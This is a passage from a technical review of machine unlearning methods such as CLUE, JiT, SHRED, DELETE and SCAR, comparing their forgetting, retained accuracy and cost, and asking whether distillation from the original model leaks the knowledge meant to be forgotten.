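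In *Supplementary Materials for CLUE*, the researchers tuned each method's settings on one class, then reused them for others. When ViT-Base forgot a CIFAR-10 class not used for tuning, retain accuracy was 96.1% with CLUE and 11.1% with gradient ascent.

### Unlearning on a Raspberry Pi

CLUE is meant for phones, home cameras and other small devices that can't store a training set. Sayyed and colleagues ran it on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer with four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, using CIFAR-100. CLUE used 25 times less energy than retraining and finished 33 times faster.

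The paper also compares CLUE with two methods that use only the forget set. Boundary Shrinking trains the model on each forget image with the label of its nearest wrong class. Boundary Expanding trains the model to assign the images to a dummy class, then deletes that class. CLUE was faster and used less energy than Boundary Expanding, but the paper reports the savings inconsistently. The abstract gives 68% for power and 90% for time, while the section on the device reverses the two figures.

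CLUE's peak memory was 2,598 megabytes on ViT-Base and 69.5 megabytes on ResNet-20, compared with 3,729 and 116.8 megabytes for Boundary Shrinking. CLUE is faster partly because it needs fewer iterations. It took 8 on ViT-Base and 5 on ResNet-20, while the boundary methods took 16 and 8. The timings are averages of five runs and include the slow first batch after a start, which is realistic for a device that unlearns only occasionally.

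### JiT: smoothing without a teacher

Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, use no teacher and no target. Their method, Just in Time (JiT), adds several random noise vectors ξ to each forget image x and minimises

average of ‖f(x) − f(x + ξ)‖ / ‖ξ‖

where f is the network being changed. The loss measures how steeply the output varies around the image. If noise of length 1 changes an output from 0.95 to 0.60, it contributes 0.35. If the output only drops to 0.94, it contributes 0.01.

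Foster and colleagues argue that a network can infer how to classify an ordinary photograph of a black cat from a million similar ones, so removing it should change almost nothing. The network's output is already flat around such a photograph, and JiT barely changes it. An unusual example that the network had to memorise is more likely to lie near a steep decision boundary. Smoothing moves the boundary towards that example and makes the network less certain about it. These effects are closer to what random-sample removal requires than DELETE's target, which sets the probability of the true class to zero for every forget image.

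In class removal, JiT often forgets too little. After it removed the rocket class from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, retain accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.5%, but the network still recognised 51.9% of rockets. With VGG11, a convolutional network, accuracy on the forgotten class was 14.2%. JiT did better on a dataset of 105 celebrities' faces, where retain accuracy fell from 94.0% to 91.4% and the network recognised the removed person 1.9% of the time.

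The loss also has a trivial solution, because a network that gives the same output for every image has a JiT loss of zero. In Sayyed and colleagues' tests, the method (under the name Lipschitz Unlearning) ended with 11.11% retain accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network that gives every image the same label gets this score on nine equally large classes.

*Supplementary Materials for CLUE* partly attributes the collapse to batch normalisation, and Foster and colleagues also advise caution with it. But the same collapse happened on ViT-Base, which doesn't use batch normalisation, so poorly suited settings seem a likelier cause. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that JiT is sensitive to its settings. They chose theirs through 250 trial runs for each type of removal, and ended with a learning rate of 0.0003 for one network and 1.5 for another.

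### SHRED: choosing which words to forget

A language model is also a classifier, because at each position in a text it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Masking can therefore work on text too. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) adapted it so that one document supplies both the material to forget and the material to keep.

In a sentence giving a person's date of birth, the private information is in the name and the date. Words such as "was born on" are ordinary English, and a model that unlearned them would write worse. To find the informative tokens, SHRED ranks the tokens in the document by the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to each, and by default selects the least likely half. It leaves out the first few tokens, which are hard to predict only because little text comes before them.

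At each selected position, SHRED removes the actual token from the teacher's probabilities and rescales the rest, as DELETE does. At the remaining positions, the target is the teacher's unchanged output. An output of (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) becomes (0, 0.6, 0.4) at a selected position and stays the same elsewhere. If the model must also forget paraphrases, SHRED removes the other likely tokens at the selected positions too. To save memory, SHRED compares teacher and student only on the teacher's most likely tokens.

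The unchanged positions take the place of a retain set. Hu and colleagues tested how much these positions help by varying the share of tokens that SHRED masks on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. Masking 50% to 75% of tokens gave the best balance of forgetting and general ability. Masking every token, which is close to an earlier method called UNDIAL, was worse.

The table covers four tests that had a retrained model for comparison. A lower forget score is better only until it reaches the retrained model's score. MUSE uses news articles and Harry Potter books, and its "kept" score measures knowledge of retained text from the same source. Hubble uses models trained with inserted facts (YAGO) or passages of literature (Gutenberg), and its "kept" score comes from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

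| Test | Forget score: before | SHRED | Retrained | Kept score: before | SHRED | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, news | 0.584 | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.552 | 0.389 | 0.550 |
| MUSE, books | 0.594 | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.669 | 0.519 | 0.745 |
| Hubble, YAGO | 1.000 | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.501 | 0.512 | 0.515 |
| Hubble, Gutenberg | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.515 |

SHRED's forgetting comes close to that of retraining in all four tests. Hu and colleagues also conclude that SHRED preserves ability consistently, but this is truer of general knowledge than of related text. The MUSE scores for retained text fell by 30% and 22%. On TOFU, the model's score for recalling the retained fictional authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. The combined ability score still rose because the model got better at answering questions about real authors and world facts, an ability that its training on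 fictional authors had suppressed.

SHRED's outputs can also keep fragments of what it removes. In the paper's example, the fictional author's birth date is June 9, 1951. The retrained model's answer is August 12, 1971, and SHRED's is March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count SHRED's answer as forgotten, although the year is right. This is only one example, but a relearning test also showed that a little of the knowledge remained. They trained each unlearned model on 40 of the 400 forgotten questions and measured how much its score on all 400 rose. The increase was 0.05 for a model that had never learned them, 0.15 for SHRED, and 0.47 and 0.67 for two methods that use a retain set.

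SHRED can only remove what the forget text contains. On a benchmark of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, it lowered accuracy by only 3 to 5 points. Hu and colleagues found a keyword from the correct answer in the forget text for 46% of the questions, but only one of the five matches they inspected concerned the same knowledge as the question.

### Where forget images are not enough

DELETE does no worse as the forget set grows, provided the classes are removed all at once. When Zhou and colleagues removed 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 classes from CIFAR-100, its retain accuracy was 1.1, 1.3, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.1 points below that of a retrained model. Gradient ascent's retain accuracy fell to 40.6% with 20 classes removed. A larger forget set changes more of the network, but it also contains more varied images, which is probably why the retention loss remains effective.

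The published code has a small flaw in that it masks only each image's own class. If both cats and dogs must be forgotten, the target for the cat photograph still assigns 60% probability to dog. Even so, forget accuracy was only 1.2% with 20 classes. Masking all the forgotten classes in every target would remove the conflict.

Removing classes one by one is much harder, and it ruined DELETE's accuracy in the DISCERN experiments. Each round has images of only one class to help preserve the model's accuracy. If the teacher is a copy of the current model each time, it also passes on the damage from every earlier round.

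A network should also be more likely to lose accuracy on classes unlike the forgotten one. It gives truck and bus tiny probabilities on cat photographs, so matching those probabilities does little to preserve the weights that distinguish trucks from buses. The gap between DELETE and retraining widens as the number of classes grows, from 0.2 points with 10 classes to 1.1 with 100 and 2.3 with 200. This evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets with more classes are also harder.

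In practice, similar classes may be the bigger problem, as in the aquarium fish experiment. Cheng and colleagues also found that repairing such damage with real retained images can undo the forgetting. The average loss on the forget set stayed level during repair, but accuracy on it rose because the loss fell on some forget images and rose on others. Using the same 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 images, Kumar and colleagues tested how well RKLU removes one kind of image from a group, such as babies from people. With RKLU, retain accuracy on ResNet-18 dropped from 79.1% to 73.0%, while retraining raised it to 82.9%.

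The approach is weakest in random-sample removal, where zero probability for the true class is the wrong target for most forget images. The harm is small when only 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images must be forgotten. RKLU lowered ResNet-18's test accuracy from 95.3% to 93.6%, and Foster and colleagues' JiT lowered VGG11's by less than a point. But a test this small hardly distinguishes unlearning from doing nothing, because VGG11 classified 92.0% of the 100 images correctly before unlearning and the retrained model classified 91.0% correctly.

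With 500 images, only 1% of the training set, RKLU's test accuracy on ResNet-18 fell to 82.5% and its forget accuracy to 80.4%. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the figures were 70.2% and 62.8%. Much of the drop in forget accuracy therefore comes from the network getting worse at the whole task. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that methods that raise the loss on a random forget set can't avoid degrading the model, because that set has the same distribution as the rest of the data. The argument concerns methods that also train on the retain set, which a forget-only method doesn't have.

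## How much accuracy is lost compared with methods that hold the retain set?

SCAR loses more accuracy on datasets with more classes. When Bonato and colleagues removed one class from ResNet-18, accuracy on test images from the remaining classes fell by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 4.6 on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 on TinyImageNet. The best methods that train on retained images lost less than a point on all three. Holding the retain set helps less when random samples are removed, and some methods that use it keep their accuracy only because they forget very little.

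### Four methods that train on retained images

Fine-tuning trains the original model further on the retain set alone, and relies on the network tending to forget what training no longer reinforces. How much it forgets depends on the setup. In the SCAR comparison, fine-tuning for 30 epochs brings forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports 47.7% after fine-tuning the whole network, but 0% after fine-tuning only the final layer, which lowered retain accuracy by about one more point.

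Bad Teacher, which Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, uses two teachers. The competent teacher T_c is the original model, and the incompetent teacher T_r is a network with random weights. The student S starts as a copy of the original and minimises

L = (1 − u) KL(T_c‖S) + u KL(T_r‖S)

where u is 1 for a forget image and 0 for a retained one. With ten classes, an untrained network gives each class very roughly 10%, so that becomes the target for a forget image that the original model called 90% cat. The student trains on all the forget images but only a small part of the retain set.

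Chundawat and colleagues chose this target rather than the lowest possible forget accuracy because a model that has forgotten Boeing aircraft should still label most of them as aeroplanes. The method behaved as intended when they removed one kind of image from one of CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups. ResNet-18's accuracy on rockets fell from 82% to 2%, compared with 3% for a retrained model. Its accuracy on babies fell only from 93% to 77%, compared with 82% for a retrained model, because the network could still learn from other pictures of people. Retain accuracy dropped by less than a percentage point in both cases.

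SCRUB uses the original model as its only teacher and has two kinds of training step. Max-steps push the student's outputs away from the teacher's on forget images, and min-steps pull them back together on retained images. According to *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), max-steps alone achieve forgetting but damage performance on everything else, so SCRUB alternates the two and finishes with extra min-steps. The min-steps also include ordinary training on the true labels. Bonato and colleagues gave this label training a weight of 0.999 and distillation only 0.001, so their version of SCRUB probably keeps its accuracy mainly by relearning from labels.

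DUCK and SCAR move forget images towards the nearest wrong class in similar ways. SCAR replaces DUCK's training on labelled retained images with distillation on surrogate images, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating how much the retain set helps.

### SCAR's results in class removal

The table gives test accuracy on the kept classes and on the removed class. The SCAR paper calls gradient ascent "negative gradient."

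| Method | Retain set? | CIFAR-10: retain | forget | CIFAR-100: retain | forget | TinyImageNet: retain | forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 88.6% | 88.3% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 68.3% | 64.6% |
| Retrained model | yes | 88.1% | 0% | 78.0% | 0% | 67.7% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | yes | 87.9% | 0% | 77.3% | 0% | 67.9% | 0% |
| SCRUB | yes | 87.9% | 0% | 77.3% | 2.0% | 68.2% | 1.2% |
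| Bad Teacher | yes | 88.9% | 2.4% | 77.2% | 6.0% | 64.1% | 11.2% |
| DUCK | yes | 85.5% | 0% | 71.6% | 1.0% | 61.3% | 0.2% |
| SCAR | no | 87.7% | 1.0% | 72.9% | 2.0% | 63.0% | 0.6% |
| Negative gradient | no | 76.3% | 0.6% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 60.1% | 0.6% |
| Random labels | no | 65.5% | 0.8% | 55.3% | 0.4% | 43.3% | 1.2% |

SCAR keeps far more accuracy than the two cruder retain-free methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it also matches SCRUB and fine-tuning, but on the two harder datasets it trails both by four to five points. This loss isn't limited to ResNet-18. When Bonato and colleagues removed CIFAR-100 classes from five networks, SCAR's retain accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.7 points.

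### SCAR's results in random-sample removal

Here the forget set is a tenth of the training images. "Test" is accuracy on the full test set, and "forget" is accuracy on the forget set, which should be close to the test accuracy after unlearning.

| Method | Retain set? | CIFAR-10: test | forget | CIFAR-100: test | forget | TinyImageNet: test | forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 88.5% | 99.5% | 77.2% | 99.6% | 68.1% | 84.8% |
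| Retrained model | yes | 84.1% | 84.6% | 77.3% | 76.9% | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| Fine-tuning | yes | 85.7% | 88.7% | 72.1% | 75.0% | 67.0% | 70.5% |
| SCRUB | yes | 78.0% | 82.5% | 73.3% | 92.5% | 68.5% | 83.1% |
| Bad Teacher | yes | 86.7% | 92.9% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 67.4% | 80.3% |
| DUCK | yes | 86.0% | 86.1% | 74.7% | 75.5% | 62.0% | 64.4% |
| SCAR | no | 86.1% | 88.4% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
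| Negative gradient | no | 79.4% | 87.1% | 60.8% | 76.8% | 54.8% | 67.3% |
| Random labels | no | 77.3% | 87.1% | 60.5% | 77.2% | 54.3% | 67.7% |

On TinyImageNet, SCRUB and Bad Teacher keep six to seven points more test accuracy than SCAR, but they forget much less. The original model is 16.8 points more accurate on the forget images than on test images. This gap is still 14.6 points after SCRUB and 12.9 after Bad Teacher, compared with 5.2 after SCAR.

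A likely reason is that training on retained images works against the forgetting. If a tenth of the bear photographs are in the forget set, training on the other nine tenths still improves the network's recognition of bears, so it labels the forgotten ones correctly again. This doesn't happen in class removal, because no retained image carries the removed label. SCAR's stopping rule adds to the difference, because it doesn't take into account how much test accuracy is lost. Bonato and colleagues ran Bad Teacher for a fixed four epochs and tuned SCRUB for the best overall score.

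Fine-tuning does better than SCAR on TinyImageNet, with a test accuracy of 67.0% against SCAR's 61.4% and a smaller remaining gap, at 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100, SCAR is slightly better on both measures.

### Is SCAR's performance "comparable"?

Bonato and colleagues describe SCAR's performance as comparable to that of the best methods that use a retain set. This is fair for CIFAR-10. On the other datasets, the claim relies on the Adaptive Unlearning Score (AUS), which can hide an accuracy loss of several points.

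In class removal on CIFAR-100, SCAR scores 0.935 and Bad Teacher 0.940. Bad Teacher's main fault is that it still recognises 6 of the removed class's 100 test images. SCAR loses 4.6 points of accuracy on the 9,900 test images of the kept classes, which is about 460 extra mistakes. Which fault matters more depends on why the class is being removed, but the two scores differ by only 0.005. The score also penalises weak forgetting only lightly in random-sample removal. On TinyImageNet, a model that has unlearned nothing scores 0.854, compared with 0.875 for SCRUB and 0.886 for SCAR.

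The paper also reports that SCAR is within one standard deviation of SCRUB on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100 this is true of the AUS, but SCRUB's AUS of 0.977 has a large standard deviation, 0.051, because SCRUB did not completely forget a few classes. SCAR's retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 4.4 points lower than SCRUB's, which varied by only 0.25 points between runs. That gap is more than twice SCAR's own standard deviation. On TinyImageNet the AUS differs by 0.046, more than either method's standard deviation.

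Bonato and colleagues acknowledge that DUCK scores higher than SCAR in random-sample removal on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. DUCK also scores higher on CIFAR-10 in their table, by 0.972 to 0.953.

Several of the baselines also deserve caution. Bonato and colleagues copied the figures for retraining, fine-tuning, DUCK, negative gradient and random labels from the DUCK paper, which all three of them co-wrote. The copied DUCK figures are lower than some in that paper, perhaps because they come from an earlier version. The DUCK paper reports that the full method kept 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in class removal and 76.7% in random-sample removal. With those figures, DUCK would lead SCAR by 4.3 and 3.5 points.

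The cruder retain-free methods may also reach higher accuracy than the table shows. Zhou and colleagues tuned the learning rate for gradient ascent and got 70.7% in a similar CIFAR-100 test, compared with 62.8% here.

The result for one baseline that Bonato and colleagues ran themselves looks wrong. L1-sparse, which prunes the network before fine-tuning it, had a test accuracy of 93.1% after random-sample removal on CIFAR-10, although the original model had only 88.5%. The L1-sparse run may have started from a different, better-trained model.

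### Time and storage

SCAR works without the retain set but is still slower than some other methods. On CIFAR-100, Bonato and colleagues measured 109 seconds to remove a class with SCAR, compared with 139 for SCRUB, 367 for fine-tuning, 56 for Bad Teacher, 13 for DUCK and 9 for negative gradient. The class statistics SCAR stores take up most of the space it saves by not keeping the retain set.

On ImageNet, a large retain set does make unlearning slow. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* reports times for removing 100 of the 1,000 classes from ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. Methods that used only the forget set took 25 to 34 minutes. SCRUB took 330 minutes, DUCK 914 and fine-tuning 1,201, while retraining took more than three days. DUCK, the fastest retain-set method on CIFAR-100, was among the slowest here. SCAR took 567 minutes, but the benchmark's version used retained images instead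 of surrogates.

### Later tests by other groups

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested SCAR alongside methods that hold the retain set, including their own, TREW. TREW fine-tunes on retained images and gives each forget image a target that favours the classes most similar to the removed one. The table shows accuracy on the remaining classes after one is removed, apparently measured on test images.

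| Dataset and network | Retrained | SCAR | SCRUB | Fine-tuning | TREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 91.1% | 85.6% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 73.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 69.5% | 66.0% | 58.9% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 63.3% | 61.5% | 62.3% | 58.9% | 62.8% |

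SCAR looks better here than in its own paper. Its gap to retraining is 0.9 to 3.6 points, and it beats fine-tuning in every row and SCRUB in three of the five. Fine-tuning and SCRUB were the strongest rivals in the SCAR paper, so their settings seem to matter about as much as access to the retain set. TREW, which uses retained images, still does better on the harder datasets, coming within 0.6 points of retraining on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

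In a larger comparison in *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) removed 100 random ImageNet classes from ResNet-50 and from Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Contrastive Unlearning, the method in the fourth row, moves the feature vectors of forget images in among those of retained images. All figures are for test images.

| Method | Retain set? | ResNet-50: retain | forget | Swin-Tiny: retain | forget |
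|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 76.5% | 76.1% | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| Retrained model | yes | 77.6% | 0% | 79.9% | 0% |
| DELETE | no | 77.2% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 2.6% |
| Contrastive Unlearning | yes | 75.5% | 0% | 76.2% | 0% |
| DUCK | yes | 72.3% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 0% |
| SCRUB | yes | 65.7% | 1.1% | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| SCAR | unclear | 77.2% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0% |

DELETE keeps more accuracy than any of the retain-set methods in the table, though it forgets slightly less completely than the best of them. SCAR keeps as much accuracy as DELETE on ResNet-50 but leaves more of the removed classes recognisable, and on Swin-Tiny its accuracy falls to chance level for 900 classes. The SCAR results may not be retain-free, because *Erase at the Core* doesn't specify which images SCAR distilled on, and two of that paper's three authors also wrote *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, which ran SCAR with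 retained images. It is also unclear why SCAR failed on Swin-Tiny, since it had worked on another transformer in Bonato and colleagues' tests.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* gives similar evidence for a simpler forget-only method, pseudo-labelling, which trains the model to assign each forget image to the retained class that the original model ranks highest. After removing 100 ImageNet classes, it had 76.9% retain accuracy on test images and 1.0% forget accuracy. DUCK and SCRUB, which use the retain set, had retain accuracies of 74.5% and 65.7%. Not all forget-only methods do this well, as gradient ascent and random labels fell to 11.3% and 13.0%. As with DELETE on CIFAR-100, a large forget set (here more than 100,000 photographs) probably helps.

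The gap also narrows on CIFAR-100 when more classes are removed at once. When Lee and colleagues removed ten classes from ResNet-50, DELETE had a retain accuracy of 75.7%, compared with 75.9% for retraining, 74.0% for SCRUB and 73.9% for DUCK.

All of these later tests remove whole classes. For random-sample removal, *CoUn* (2025) gives a benchmark for methods that use the retain set. On CIFAR-10, apparently in this setting, four such methods came within 0.9 points of the retrained model's 94.7% test accuracy, and adding a contrastive loss brought all four within 0.2 points. Retain-free methods that use only the forget set are much weaker at random-sample removal. SCAR's results come from its own paper, which used a less accurate network.

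### Where the damage falls

Forgetting mainly lowers accuracy on images similar to the forgotten ones, as in the aquarium fish experiment. Dolgova and Stich (2026) measured this in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* by deleting half of the couch images from CIFAR-100. A retrained model can still learn couches from the other half. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-56 after unlearning. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would change without the deleted images and applies that change.

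| Method | All test images | Couches in the test set | Couches in the retain set | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 72.1% | 49.6% | 99.7% | 47.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Random labels | 67.9% | 50.2% | 88.2% | 73.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6% | 31.0% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5% | 32.0% | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 70.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% | 53.4% |

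Influence unlearning loses only 0.6 points of accuracy over all test images, but 17.6 points on couches. Gradient ascent lowers accuracy on couches by about as much, and misclassifies a third of the couch images it was supposed to keep.

Dolgova and Stich derive this pattern for simple linear models. With gradient ascent on one deleted example x_f, each step moves the weights along x_f, and so changes the prediction for another example x_q in proportion to their inner product. On average, the extra squared error compared with retraining is approximately

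c σ² ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

where σ² is the noise in the data and c does not depend on x_q. For feature vectors of length 1, an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.3.

Their analysis of random labels shows why the retain set does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a two-class model scores images with a weighted sum of two features. A retained image has features (1, 0) and should score 2, so retraining gives weights of (2, 0). The deleted image has features (0.8, 0.6), and training it on random labels pushes its score to 0. Training on the retained image at the same time keeps that image's score at 2 but leads to weights of (2, −2.67). A new image halfway between the two, at (0.9, 0.3), then scores 1.0 instead of the 1.8 it would score after retraining.

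Fine-tuning on the whole retain set restores accuracy on the retained training images, but not necessarily on new images that resemble the deleted ones. Accuracy on the retained training images can therefore be perfect while some accuracy on new images is still lost, so test images give a fairer measure.

When Cheng and colleagues tested other methods for unlearning the aquarium fish class, fine-tuning preserved accuracy on the retained classes but caused little forgetting. DELETE and several others made the model forget the class almost completely but reduced its accuracy on retained classes, especially the other kinds of fish.

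Neither group tested SCAR, but SCAR does nothing specifically to protect the forget set's neighbours. When the forget set is a random sample, SCAR's wrong-class targets conflict with a retrained model's predictions, much as random labels do. Its surrogate images are drawn at random, so few are likely to resemble any given forget image. SCAR may therefore lose more accuracy near the forget set than its average accuracy suggests.

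Dolgova and Stich's remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small network on the retained images most similar to the forget set, then uses its predictions as targets for the deleted images while fine-tuning on the retain set. In the couch experiment, this took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining, and cut the accuracy loss on couches in the test set to 6.6 points. When they trained the small network on randomly chosen retained images instead, the loss was 12.0 points and accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0%, far below the retrained model's 47.4%. A retain-free method can't use this remedy because training the small network requires retained images similar to the forgotten ones.

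## Does the original model, used as teacher, pass on what should be forgotten?

SCAR and most other retain-free methods preserve accuracy by copying the original model, which was trained on the forget set. Its outputs on unrelated images may therefore teach the student what it should forget. Hinton and colleagues showed that a student can learn classes it never sees. They trained one only on pictures of 7s and 8s, and it learned to recognise the other eight digits from the small probabilities that the teacher gave them. The student misclassified 47.3% of the test digits at first, but only 13.2% after they lowered its built-in scores for 7 and 8.

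### Blocking the forgotten class

When Zhang and colleagues developed ISPF, they tested the simplest defence, which was to train new students on generated images and discard every image that the teacher labelled as the forgotten class. The table gives accuracy on test images of the forgotten class, averaged over ten runs that each removed a different class.

| Dataset and network | Original model | Plain distillation | Distillation with blocking |
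|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, AllCNN | 93.9% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 90.9% | 84.9% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.0% | 83.3% | 48.5% |

On SVHN with AllCNN, blocking made almost no difference. Even in the best case, the student recognised nearly half the images of a class it had never seen. When Zhang and colleagues trained the students on the class again, the students returned to about the original accuracy in 4% to 12% of the steps that a retrained model needed.

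The leak comes from images that the teacher assigns to other classes. Suppose the teacher gives an image probabilities of 50% dog, 45% cat and 5% fox. The image passes the block because dog ranks first, but the student still learns to give cat a probability of 45%. After training on many such images, the student's cat score rises with every cat-like feature, and a real cat has more of these features than any image the student trained on.

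GKT's stricter filter, with its 1% limit, brought forget accuracy to zero in all four settings, which supports this explanation. The difference comes from images where the forgotten class has a probability above 1% but doesn't rank first.

Generated images may leak more about the missing class than photographs would, because the generator drifts towards images that resemble it. But ordinary photographs can also pass on knowledge of a class that none of them shows, as Frank and Davis found when they removed the shared classes from ImageNet.

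### Traces of single images

The concern is different when the images to be forgotten are a random sample, because the student should keep every class and lose only what the teacher memorised about those images. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether memorised information survives distillation. They trained teachers on images from a pool of 30,000 CIFAR-10 images. After removing near-duplicates, they trained students on the teachers' probabilities for 14,725 other images. Their membership inference attack compares a model's output on an image with the outputs of many networks the attacker has trained, some with that image and some without it.

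Distillation made the attack less accurate on average, but for one image in twenty it gave little protection, lowering the attack's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points. Another attack used only predictions for other images. For a photograph of a red parrot, predictions for ten other images were enough to tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the training set, where guessing would give 50%. Only two of the ten showed birds. The rest had similar red hues, and training on the parrot had led the teacher to give them a slightly higher probability of being birds.

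The parrot is an extreme case, and the attack needed 4,000 comparison networks. The distillation images also came from the same dataset as the training images, whereas SCAR's surrogates mostly come from elsewhere. Jagielski and colleagues found more leakage when the distillation images included near-duplicates of the training images. This matters for SCAR on TinyImageNet, whose ImageNet surrogates probably include some of the forget images. An engineer who has the forget set could search the surrogates for copies and remove them.

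Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, isolated memorisation by giving random labels to random points, so there was no pattern to learn. With three classes, a small teacher memorised every label. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points got about 50% of the remaining labels right, while a student trained only on the labels got about 30%, no better than guessing. In a second experiment, the teacher had memorised sums without learning the rule behind them. With enough examples, students recovered all the memorised sums held back from them, but did no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen.

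A higher temperature increased the leak in both studies, strongly in Behrens and Zdeborová's and mildly in Jagielski and colleagues'. SCAR raises the teacher's temperature in random-sample removal, where the goal is to remove memorised detail. The teacher's outputs may therefore carry more information about the forget set.

### Learning digits from noise

The student in these experiments received probabilities for the classes in question. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can learn about classes without these probabilities if it starts from the same weights as the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three auxiliary outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on the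 digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights and trained on 60,000 images of pure noise, matching only the three auxiliary outputs. It still classified 55% of the test digits correctly on average, ranging from 26% to 76% across runs.

This transfer requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. In their version of the experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026) measured 75.2% accuracy when the initial weights were the same and 9.5%, about chance, when they were different.

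An example with two weights shows why. Suppose learning the digits moved the teacher's weights by d = (2, 1) from the starting point it shares with the student. If an auxiliary output has gradient g = (1, 1) with respect to the weights on one noise image, the teacher's output is higher than the student's by g·d = 3. A training step that narrows this gap moves the student's weights in the direction 3g = (3, 3), and the dot product of this direction with d is 9. For a noise image with g = (1, −3), the gap is −1, the step is in the direction (−1, 3), and the dot product is 1. The dot product is always the square of the gap, so it can't be negative. If the student started elsewhere, the gap would also reflect the distance between the two starting points, and the step could just as easily lead away from what the teacher learned.

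Li and colleagues derive a similar result for a single training step in a real network. Over many steps the overlap is weak but persistent. Kitkana and Arora found it positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part from each step, digit accuracy dropped to 10%, although the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before.

The language-model version of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's preference for cats from lists of numbers, is more contentious. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that trains a small set of added weights. The digit experiment trains the whole network, so this dispute doesn't affect it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reproduced the digit result, but found that the explanation it gives for language models doesn't account for that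 result.

### What this implies for SCAR

SCAR's student starts as an exact copy of its teacher, so the two are more alike than the teacher and student in any of these experiments. Unlike those students, SCAR's already has the knowledge it is meant to forget. The danger is that distillation will stop it from losing that knowledge.

The arithmetic of the two-weight example suggests how the teacher could pass on what should be forgotten. At first the student and teacher agree. The forgetting loss then moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, and each distillation step tends to reverse part of that movement. This repairs the filters that forgetting damaged. But the distillation loss measures only disagreement with the teacher on surrogate images, so it also counteracts changes that forgetting requires.

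SCAR's choice of images adds to the risk. Standard SCAR also distils on surrogate images that the teacher assigns to the forgotten class, and the published loss trains the student to keep assigning them to that class. The self-forget variant leaves these images out, but the same rule failed in Zhang and colleagues' blocking experiment.

This is inference, because nobody appears to have measured the leak in SCAR itself. Bonato and colleagues did run SCAR with distillation alone, but the student already knew the forget set, so the test couldn't show whether surrogate images would teach the forget set to a student that didn't. One could test this directly by continuing to train a model after SCAR has finished unlearning, using only the distillation loss, and checking whether accuracy on the forget set rises. It would also help to train a new network on the same surrogates and measure how well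 it recognises the forgotten class.

### Forgetting harder, or hiding the answer

SCAR's forgetting loss works against any leak from the teacher because it keeps pushing the forget images towards wrong classes during distillation. This seems to work for class removal, at least as measured by accuracy. On CIFAR-100, adding distillation to the forgetting loss did not raise forget accuracy. This result is less reassuring for random-sample removal, where SCAR stops as soon as forget accuracy reaches its threshold, and accuracy is a poor measure of what the network retains about single images.

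Another defence is to mask the forgotten class in the teacher's outputs, as ISPF does. With AllCNN, ISPF's students needed at least about 90% as many steps as a retrained model to relearn the class. With ResNet-18, they needed only 45% as many on SVHN and 28% on CIFAR-10, so masking may not have removed all information about the class.

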